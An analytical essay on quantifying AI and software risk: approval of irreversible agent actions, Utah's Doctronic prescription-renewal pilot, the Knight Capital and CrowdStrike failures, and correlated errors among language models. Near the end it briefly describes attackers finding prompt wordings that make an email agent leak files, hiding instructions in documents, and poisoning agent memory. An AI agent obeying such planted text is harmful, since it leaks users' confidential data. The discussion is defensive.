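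on average. With hourly backups it costs $2,000. That cut of more than twelvefold is worth about 1.1 nines, and no one had to improve the model. It works only if the agent can't delete the backups too, and if someone regularly checks that they can be restored. People must also know that the backup exists. Lemkin had a way to undo the damage and thought he didn't.

But a better backup is a one-time gain, while the number of actions keeps growing. Output tripled in a little over a year at the company that He and colleagues studied. At that pace, growth would cancel out a twelvefold cut in about two and a half years.

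### Approving only what can't be undone

Human approval is the most expensive safeguard, so it makes sense to save it for irreversible actions. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, 0.8% of them irreversible, as in Anthropic's data, and one in 1,000 actions of either kind is wrong. An error costs $5 if it can be undone and $1,000 if it can't. Without any approval, expected harm is about $130 a day. Irreversible errors account for $80 of that, though they occur less than once a week.

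| What a person approves | Time per day | Cost of that time at $30 an hour | Harm prevented if the person catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, 12 seconds each | 33 hours | $1,000 | $117 |
| Irreversible actions only, one minute each | 80 minutes | $40 | $72 |

Approving only the irreversible actions prevents more than half of the harm for 4% of the cost. It would stop being worthwhile if an irreversible error cost less than about $560. The 90% catch rate is an assumption, and it is more plausible for someone who makes 80 decisions a day than for someone who clicks "approve" thousands of times.

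This approach also slows the agents down. If a person takes ten minutes to respond to each request, the 80 requests add more than 13 hours of waiting a day across all the agents. Someone also has to decide in advance which actions count as irreversible, and any irreversible action they miss goes ahead without approval.

Approval time grows with the number of actions. If 0.8% of the billion decisions that Anthropic's agents made in August had been irreversible, people would have had to approve eight million of them. At a minute each, that is full-time work for more than 800 people. The real share may be much lower, since research agents work mostly on internal systems. But a company running agents on that scale can have people approve only a small fraction of one percent of the agents' actions.

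## Prescription renewals in Utah: the evidence needed to hand over a medical decision

Before people stop approving an AI system's actions one by one, they need evidence that it rarely makes harmful mistakes. Utah is gathering such evidence for the medical decision of whether a patient with a chronic condition should keep taking a drug. In January 2026 the state announced that Doctronic, a health technology company, could use AI to renew prescriptions. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described the renewals as happening "without physician involvement". But in August doctors were still approving every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

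### What the state allowed

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, although the title still calls it a draft. Utah would not enforce certain licensing rules against Doctronic for 12 months if the company followed an agreed procedure.

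A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic compares this with pharmacy records held by the Surescripts network. Its AI then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. It can approve a supply of 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose. It must pass the case to a doctor if the records conflict, the case is complex or the drug appears to be causing harm. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

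The original list had 192 entries, from vitamins and antihistamines to antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners. It left out controlled substances, injectables and, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. However, the list included the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and the same memorandum proposes that patients have current laboratory results on file before the AI renews either drug. The state has since removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

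Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the AI, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The 2025 agreement did not require malpractice insurance, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says companies in the program must now buy it or insure themselves. Doctronic's terms of service had excluded all liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May the office proposed removing that exclusion and lifting the cap for renewals.

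### The 99.2% claim

Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 patients, in which its AI and a clinician chose matching treatment plans 99.2% of the time. But the study covered urgent-care consultations, not prescription renewals, and Doctronic's two founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, co-wrote it.

The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases. In the other 19%, the two almost always recommended similar treatment despite disagreeing on the diagnosis. Many minor illnesses seen in urgent care call for the same rest and painkillers, so agreement on treatment is a fairly easy test to pass.

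A rate of 99.2% means four disagreements in 500 cases, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 0.2% to 2%. Even if none of the four would have harmed anyone, the true rate of harmful errors could still be as high as 0.6% by the rule of three, or 600 in every 100,000 renewals.

To show with 95% confidence that its rate of harmful errors is no higher than one in 10,000, Doctronic would need 30,000 cases without a harmful error. If one harmful error occurred, it would need about 47,000 cases in total. The cases would also have to be prescription renewals for patients like those who will use the service.

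### Agreeing with a doctor and being right

The pilot has produced more relevant evidence. In its first five months, the AI approved 72% of requests and referred 28% to a doctor, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the approvals and wanted more information before deciding on the rest. They agreed with 69% of the referrals and called the other 31% overly cautious.

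These percentages look different when applied to 1,000 requests:

| | Doctor would renew | Doctor would not renew yet |
|---|---|---|
| AI approved | 655 | 65 |
| AI referred to a doctor | 87 | 193 |

The table is based on the assumption that doctors would have renewed the prescriptions they thought the AI was too cautious about. On that assumption, the AI agreed with doctors on 848 requests. A program that approved everything would have agreed with them on 742, because doctors would have renewed most requests. The 258 requests that doctors would not have renewed yet are a harder test, and the AI approved a quarter of them.

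That overstates the problem, because a second doctor usually thought the extra information was unnecessary. Agreement rises from 91% to 97% if we count approvals that either doctor accepted. But the second doctor reviewed only the approvals that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the figure. A second doctor might have objected to some of the other 91%.

The reviewers also judged each case on the information the AI had collected. The office lists facts that pharmacy records can miss, such as new kidney disease, a recent pregnancy or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. If the patient doesn't mention them, the AI and the reviewer may both wrongly approve the renewal.

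Doctors also disagree among themselves. Utah officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This suggests that the AI's decisions fall within the normal range of medical opinion, but agreement is a crude measure. If two doctors differ on several cases in every hundred, their disagreements with the AI can't show whether its error rate is as low as one in 10,000.

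A better test would track patient outcomes, for instance by comparing hospital admissions after AI renewals with those after doctors' renewals for similar patients. So far the results come from a small sample reviewed by Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has begun an independent evaluation. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctors had to authorize every request, so this result reflects the combined performance of the AI and the doctors.

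### How often doctors get it wrong

In a 2012 study for Britain's General Medical Council, Avery and colleagues had pharmacists check the records of 1,777 patients in general practice. About one prescription item in 20 had a prescribing or monitoring error, and one in 550 had a severe error. That severe error rate is about 180 per 100,000, less than a third of the rate that 500 cases without a severe error would still allow. Doctronic would need about 1,650 such cases to show that it was no worse than the human prescribers in the study.

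This comparison is rough because the British study covered new prescriptions as well as renewals and counted errors whether or not they hurt anyone. Its pharmacists also had patients' medical records, so they could find mistakes that someone reading only the AI's conversation would miss. Still, none of these numbers support Oskowitz's claim, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review, that the system is "infinitely safer than a human doctor."

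Patients can also be harmed by going without a drug. The office cites estimates that not taking medication as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable costs. Those totals include people who forget their pills, dislike the side effects or can't pay. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, but his figure includes people who can't afford the drug, and a faster renewal won't help them much.

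Suppose that the AI's wrong renewals seriously harm 20 people per 100,000 renewals, and that one in 200 people whose treatment lapses comes to serious harm. Leaving aside the mistakes doctors would have made, the service does more good than harm if it prevents more than 4,000 lapses, or one for every 25 renewals. That seems plausible if many users have no regular doctor, but less so if most would have received the same renewal from their own doctor a few days later. Estimates of the share of American adults without a regular doctor run from about 10% to 25%. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits at its three-month update.

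### The case for and against

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the program immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical judgment, and that patients who keep getting refills without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians added that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a condition is getting worse.

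Officials refused to suspend it, pointing out in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a doctor was reviewing every renewal. That is a good answer for the first stage, but the board objected mainly to what comes after it.

Supporters have a stronger argument when they compare the AI with how renewals work now. The AI at least asks about side effects and interactions every time. According to the office's memorandum, a covering clinician often approves renewals from a queue without looking closely at recent results. Pharmacists in most states can also supply an emergency refill from dispensing records alone, and in Utah that refill can cover 30 days.

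The office concedes that emergency refills are an imperfect comparison, because a patient's history matters most in chronic illness, which is what Doctronic handles. It still recommended only encouraging patients to share their medical records or see a doctor by video, since a requirement would shut out some of the people with the least access to care. This is reasonable for patients without a doctor, but when a patient has one, the AI may be deciding with less information than the doctor would have, and the doctor may never hear about the renewal. Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that informing the doctor is up to the patient, although Doctronic sends its renewals to Surescripts.

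Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, also warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes a system after approval without the same scrutiny. The state's wider program is growing. It has authorized a second company, Legion Health, to renew psychiatric prescriptions. In October 2026 it announced a third renewal service, August AI, for about 148 drugs, and a separate pilot for treating acne, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

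### Handing over in stages

The Doctronic agreement hands the decision over in three stages. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards. From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, along with the cases the AI refers to them.

The table shows what each stage could detect, assuming each patient has one renewal and reviewers recognize every harmful error. The last row assumes 100,000 renewals a year and a 10% sample.

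| Stage | Cases reviewed | Error rate with a 95% chance of appearing at least once | Chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before issue | 250 | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Review after issue | 1,000 | 0.3% | 10% |
| Random sample, one year | 10,000 | 0.03% | 63% |

Each stage limits the harm from errors the previous one may have missed. If one renewal in 100 were dangerous, the first stage would probably reveal the problem while a doctor could still stop the prescription. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, about one patient would receive a dangerous renewal in the second stage, before wider use began. But the first two stages together could show only that the rate is below 0.24%, and that limit is above the British rate of severe errors.

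The second stage would provide even weaker evidence if Doctronic reviewed only 10% of that stage's cases, as Fierce Healthcare reports. A hundred reviews can rule out only error rates above 3%.

In the third stage, most errors take effect without anyone reviewing them. Suppose a software update raises the harmful error rate to one in 1,000. Doctors would need to review about 3,000 renewals to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such error. By then the system would have issued 30,000 renewals over more than three months, about 30 of them harmful.

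Doctors can prevent more harm by concentrating on risky cases. If a tenth of renewals account for 80% of harmful errors, and doctors catch 90% of the errors they see, reviewing that tenth before the prescriptions are issued prevents 72% of harmful errors. Reviewing a random tenth prevents 9%. Doctors still need to review a random sample as well, because checking only the risky cases would miss mistakes in cases that look easy.

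The state has tightened the first stage, which originally ended after 250 patients in total. Each group of drugs now needs its own 250 prescriptions. If the groups are the nine classes on the original list, that makes 2,250 reviews, though each group's 250 reviews still support only a 1.2% limit. The office says the evidence it requires rises with the risk, yet a group that includes vitamins needs the same 250 prescriptions as the blood thinners. The office has instead proposed extra checks for riskier drugs, including questions about bleeding before every blood thinner refill and a doctor's visit after about 90 days.

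Two weaknesses remain. Doctronic must report harm that it becomes aware of, but it may never learn about a patient who starts bleeding and goes to a hospital that doesn't know of the company. Oskowitz also says that Doctronic can tune the system to approve more of the cases that doctors thought it was too cautious about. The AI would not have approved these requests before, so its record of past approvals is poor evidence about them. Reviewing each of these new approvals before the prescription is issued, as in the first stage, would provide the missing evidence.

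### What device regulators ask

Utah can waive only its own rules. KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, said in January that the program fell outside its purview and had signaled by July that it did not plan to intervene. US law exempts some software that advises clinicians, but only if they can independently review the basis for its advice. Software that makes the decision for a patient doesn't fit that exemption.

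The FDA's best-known precedent is IDx-DR, which it authorized in 2018 to detect diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the images. The manufacturer tested it on 900 patients in primary care and compared its answers with expert readings of more detailed images. The system detected about 87% of cases and correctly ruled out the disease in about 90% of patients who didn't have it. Both rates are well below 99%, but the test used a more reliable standard than an ordinary doctor's opinion.

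European Union rules classify software by the harm a wrong decision could do. Software that informs treatment is at least class IIa, which means an independent body must assess it. It moves to IIb if an error could seriously worsen a patient's health, and to III, the strictest class, if an error could cause death or irreversible damage. By that logic, software that renews blood thinners would need much stronger evidence than software that renews antihistamines. Neither the EU nor the FDA sets a general maximum error rate, so manufacturers have to show that the benefits of a particular use outweigh its risks.

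## Knight Capital and CrowdStrike: when error rate times cost misleads

To weigh a system's benefits against its risks, people need to estimate how much harm an error would do, and past errors can be a poor guide. The failures at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 and the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 are examples. Each began with a small mistake that had caused no trouble for months or years, in ordinary software rather than a language model.

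### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to the exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated the failure and, in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), traced it to Power Peg, code that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

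Power Peg sent out small orders until a counter showed that it had traded as many shares as the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. The old code stayed on Knight's servers, and if anything switched it on again, it would keep sending orders after the customer's order had been filled.

In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a trading program that the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch. The programmers planned to delete Power Peg and reuse the setting that had once switched it on. But a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

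The exchange's program began on August 1. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth, the reused setting switched on Power Peg, which kept trading after it had filled each order. Knight made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 small customer orders. It bought about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions.

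The size of the loss depended mainly on how long the error ran. If an error loses r dollars a minute and runs for T minutes, its cost is

C = r × T

Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. At that pace, stopping the orders after one minute would have saved about $450 million, although the mistake would have been the same.

Knight had chances to stop sooner. From about 8 a.m. its systems sent staff 97 emails with the error message "Power Peg disabled", but staff did not usually read such messages. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit. At the average pace, the positions passed it within a second, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could block orders. Its monitoring screen did not show the limits or raise an alarm, so someone had to know the limit and notice that the firm had exceeded it. Engineers then tried to fix the problem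 by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which switched on Power Peg there too.

### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs inside the core of Windows to detect signs of attack, and a fault there can crash the whole computer. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released an update at 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, and withdrew it at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update disabled about 8.5 million computers.

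The update contained search patterns, not program code. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a new type of pattern had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to match against them. In tests, and in the first four updates of this type, the 21st field accepted anything, so Falcon never tried to read a 21st value. The July update was the first to require one, and when Falcon tried to read the missing value, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the update because it was built on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values.

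The four earlier updates were weak evidence that the next one would be safe. Computers running the same software respond to an update in the same way, so each update was a single trial, however many computers it reached. Four successes show only that the failure rate per update is below 53%, with 95% confidence. If each update reached about 8.5 million computers, counting every installation as a separate trial would give 34 million trials without a crash, and the rule of three would misleadingly put the crash rate below about one in 11 million. CrowdStrike nonetheless listed the four successes among its reasons for releasing the new update.

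Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it, but recovering the crashed ones took much longer. Ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were online again.

### When copies fail together

If a company runs 1,000 copies of an AI agent, and each copy has a 0.1% chance per day of making an error that costs $1,000, the expected harm is $1,000 a day. If the copies fail independently, the company will usually have no more than two errors a day, and will have ten or more on the same day about once in 25,000 years.

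Now suppose that all the copies share one fault. The company loses nothing on 999 days out of 1,000 and $1 million on the remaining day. The average loss is still $1,000 a day. But a company with reserves of $500,000 could absorb the scattered errors indefinitely, while the shared fault would bankrupt it after about three years on average.

The average also rises if simultaneous errors make each other worse. An airport can work around one broken check-in computer but not a thousand, and San Francisco's drivers could steer around one stalled robotaxi but not dozens. Suppose one failure costs $1,000 and the cost grows with the square of the number of copies that fail on the same day, so ten failures cost $100,000. Expected harm is then about $2,000 a day if the copies fail independently and $1 million a day if they all fail together.

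Microsoft estimated that CrowdStrike's update affected fewer than 1% of all Windows machines. It attributed the broad disruption to CrowdStrike's popularity with organizations that run critical services.

### Evidence that language models share errors

Copies of one model share its faults. Using models from several companies should help only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, whose questions had more options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

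Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Some of the agreement may come from the questions, since a good multiple-choice question includes a tempting wrong answer. The measure also leaves out how often two models are wrong at the same time.

Shared errors weaken any check that relies on a second model. A model marking another's answers tends to accept mistakes it would have made itself, and Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrated models less accurate than themselves. They also simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% or so that would be expected if employers ranked them at random. Some of those applicants were presumably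 unsuitable, so error doesn't explain all of the difference.

Majority voting is also less reliable when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

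The results for code are slightly better. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) updated the classic experiment on separately written programs, using twelve language models as the programmers. On 224 contest-style problems, a vote among five programs raised the success rate from 88% to 91%. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have raised it to about 95%. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the gain that independence would have allowed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a more encouraging experiment, in which a vote among three programs cut average failures from about 387 to 131. But it argues that buying from different vendors is weak evidence of independence, because vendors train on overlapping public text.

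Voting can't help when every model is wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 math problems. All 67 failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, so no method of choosing among their answers could exceed 94.8% accuracy. Based on how often pairs of models failed together, Chen would have expected all of them to fail on only 2.3%. A company that checks its models two at a time may therefore underestimate the chance of a total failure. With only 17 such problems, though, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A problem whose official answer is wrong would also look like one that every model fails.

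Forecasts show how little a second and third opinion can add. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If n forecasters make equally large errors with correlation ρ, their average is as good as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

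*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) finds a similar pattern in numerical estimates. Different small models tended to be wrong about the same quantities in the same direction, so averaging their answers does not remove the shared error. The cause could be similar training text, the questions themselves, or mistakes in the answer key.

Errors that models share can also be dangerous ones. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested groups of three models on medical questions and found that many of each group's high-risk errors were unanimous.

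Most of this evidence comes from test questions and short programs, not from agents working on live systems. But Pan and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents running the same model often failed together. They warn engineers not to multiply component reliabilities without evidence that the components fail independently.

### Costs with no dependable average

Anyone who estimates an average cost from past errors needs a record long enough to include the expensive ones. Suppose that one error in 10,000 costs $1 million and the rest cost $1. The true average is $101. But a company that has recorded 1,000 errors has a 90% chance of never having seen an expensive one, in which case it would estimate the average at $1.

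Statisticians call costs heavy-tailed when a few rare losses make up much of the total. Knight's losses fit this description. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using test data when the market opened, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Its loss the following August was about 61 times as large. The average of the two is about $234 million, which is far from either loss and depends almost entirely on the larger one.

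Some distributions have no finite average at all. Let the chance that an error costs more than x dollars be

P(cost > x) = 1/√x, for x ≥ 1

In that case, half of all errors cost less than $4, but one in ten costs more than $100 and one in 1,000 costs more than $1 million. As a company records more errors, larger and larger losses keep raising the average cost per error, so it never settles at a stable value.

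Real losses have some upper limit, so the average is finite, but it depends on that limit. If no error can cost more than c dollars, the average is 2√c − 1. That is about $2,000 for a limit of $1 million and about $63,000 for a limit of $1 billion. To calculate its average cost, the company would have to know its largest possible loss, which it has never had.

Pan and colleagues think the severity of AI agent failures is often heavy-tailed, with most failures harmless and a few catastrophic. They offer no data on the distribution, and they still suggest probability times average severity as a simple measure of risk.

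### Losses a company can't survive

CrowdStrike's customers got their computers back, but Knight had serious problems meeting regulators' capital requirements because of its loss. Eleven months later, its parent company merged with another firm.

A company can't average out a loss that it doesn't survive. Consider a trading system that earns $20,000 a day and has a 0.1% chance per day of wiping out the firm's $10 million. The expected loss is $10,000 a day, which leaves an average profit of $10,000. But the chance that the firm survives n days is

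(1 − p)ⁿ

A firm with a 1 in 1,000 risk of ruin each trading day has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 trading days and an 8% chance of surviving 2,500, or about ten years. Multiplying the daily risk by the number of days gives 2.5 expected ruins in those ten years, but a firm can be ruined only once. For a 95% chance of surviving ten years, the daily risk must be no more than about 1 in 49,000.

Over a longer period, a firm's survival depends on whether its risk keeps falling. If the chance of ruin stays at 1% a year, ruin is eventually certain. If that chance halves every year, all the future risks add up to 2%, and the firm has about a 98% chance of surviving indefinitely. But if the risk per action halves every year while the number of risky actions doubles, the yearly risk stays at 1%.

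### Attackers look for the inputs that fail

Knight and CrowdStrike ran into their failing inputs by accident, but an attacker searches for inputs that cause failures. An email agent that leaks a confidential file in response to one ordinary message in ten million will do so about once every ten days if it handles a million messages a day. An attacker who finds a wording that triggers the leak can send it 1,000 times in an afternoon.

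If a share a of all messages are attacks, and a share q of attacks succeed, the actual error rate is

(1 − a) × p + a × q

If one message in 1,000 is an attack and half the attacks succeed, the agent leaks a file in response to about one message in 2,000. That is 5,000 times the rate testers would measure on ordinary mail.

Attackers can also keep trying new wordings. If each has a 1% chance of working, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. The attacker can then use the wording that worked against every copy of the same model, so attacks cause correlated errors too. Adding other models may not prevent this. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points to attacks that transfer from one model to another.

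An attacker doesn't need to contact the agent. Pan and colleagues describe attacks that hide instructions in documents an agent will read, or plant false entries in its memory that can affect its behavior after the original document is gone. They recommend adversarial tests as well as random ones. Adversarial tests can prove that an attack works, but they can't easily show that no attack will, because real attackers may have more skill or time than the testers.

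### Better systems get riskier work

The formula treats p, N and C as separate numbers, but owners decide what to delegate after seeing how reliable a system is. A sensible owner delegates an action if its expected harm is below its benefit, b. For the riskiest action worth delegating,

p × C = b, so C = b/p

If each action saves $1 of work and the error rate is 1%, the owner delegates actions where an error costs up to $100. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, that limit rises to $1,000. The riskiest delegated actions still have an expected harm of $1 each, even though the system makes errors a tenth as often. If the stakes are spread evenly between zero and the limit, the average action has an expected harm of 50 cents at either error rate, so total expected harm grows in proportion to the number of actions.

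The owner still gets $1 of benefit for every 50 cents of harm. The result also depends on high-stakes work being available. If no action could cost more than $200, the tenfold improvement would cut average harm from 50 cents to 10 cents.

Owners may accept more expected harm than an action's benefit justifies if other people bear part of the harm. During the 45 minutes of Knight's faulty trading, 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while the firm's trades made up over half of the volume, and some other traders got worse prices as a result. An owner who pays for only a tenth of the harm will delegate actions that do up to $10 of expected harm for $1 of benefit. An owner who pays for all of it will do the same if a clean record persuades them that the system is ten times more reliable than it is.

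This is a model of how people might behave, not a measurement. Experienced Claude Code users turn off approval more often than new users, which fits the model but doesn't confirm it. If people raise the stakes only threefold when the error rate falls tenfold, harm per action still drops by 70%.

### What the formula can still do

All these problems come from using one error rate and one average cost, usually estimated from past errors. Expected losses add up even when errors are correlated, so N × p × C still gives the right average, as long as C includes the extra cost of errors that happen together. Most of the other problems disappear if analysts list separate scenarios, as Kaplan and Garrick proposed, and consider the full range of losses, not just the average.

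The table does this for an imaginary trading firm. The two larger costs are Knight's, but the frequencies are invented.

| Scenario | Frequency | Cost each time | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | 100 a year | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Test data in live trading | Once in 10 years | $7.5 million | $750,000 |
| Runaway orders for 45 minutes | Once in 100 years | $460 million | $4.6 million |

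Runaway orders account for 84% of the expected cost, though ordinary mistakes are 10,000 times as common. Used this way, the formula leads the firm to the right remedy, an automatic stop after one minute. The stop would cut the cost of a runaway to about $10 million and the firm's total expected cost from $5.45 million a year to about $950,000.

The weak point is the estimate of "once in 100 years", which nobody could have derived from Knight's records. If the true frequency were once in 1,000 years, runaway orders would cost an average of $460,000 a year instead of $4.6 million, and the firm might spend its money elsewhere. Scenario analysis is the right method, but its results depend most on the numbers that are hardest to find. For rare disasters, a hard limit on losses is more useful because it works whatever the probability.

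### Limits, cut-offs and staggered updates

US brokers already had to have such limits when Knight failed. An SEC rule adopted in November 2010 requires them to automatically block orders that would exceed preset capital limits or appear to be duplicates. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed a certificate that he believed confirmed the firm's compliance. But in its initial review, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order program itself malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

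Several inexpensive measures might have prevented the loss. A second technician could have noticed the missed server. A program that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones could have stopped the trading even if no one knew the cause, because Knight was sending millions of orders in response to 212 incoming ones. The SEC also found that technical staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

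A limit has to cover all copies of a system together. If a company runs 10,000 agents and lets each spend $500, a shared fault could cost it $5 million. Knight had limits for some of its trading groups, but no automatic limit for the whole firm. Cut-offs also sometimes stop legitimate work.

CrowdStrike already staggered updates to Falcon's program code. It installed each new version on its own computers first and then on those of early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Search patterns skipped these stages because they were meant to respond quickly to new threats. After the failure, CrowdStrike began releasing search patterns in stages too and gave customers more control over when to install them. If it had sent the July update to 1% of the affected computers first and waited for the results, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. However,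 customers who get an update later stay exposed to new attacks for longer.

Staggering a release catches a fault only if the early users trigger it. The mismatch between 21 fields and 20 values had been in Falcon since February, in a version that went through all the usual stages, but no pattern required the 21st value until July. Knight had also installed its new code over several days, but the orders that switched on Power Peg did not arrive until August 1. CrowdStrike therefore also changed its tests to try a specific value in every field, and made Falcon check how many values it has before reading them.

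Pan and colleagues want the separate software that enforces an AI agent's limits to respond more strongly as the risk grows, from extra logging to pausing the agent, asking a person, blocking the action or isolating the system. They acknowledge that such practices are not yet "controls with quantified effects on field reliability". A spending limit needs less evidence than most controls, because an agent that can spend only $500 can't lose more than that, as long as money is the only thing it can lose.
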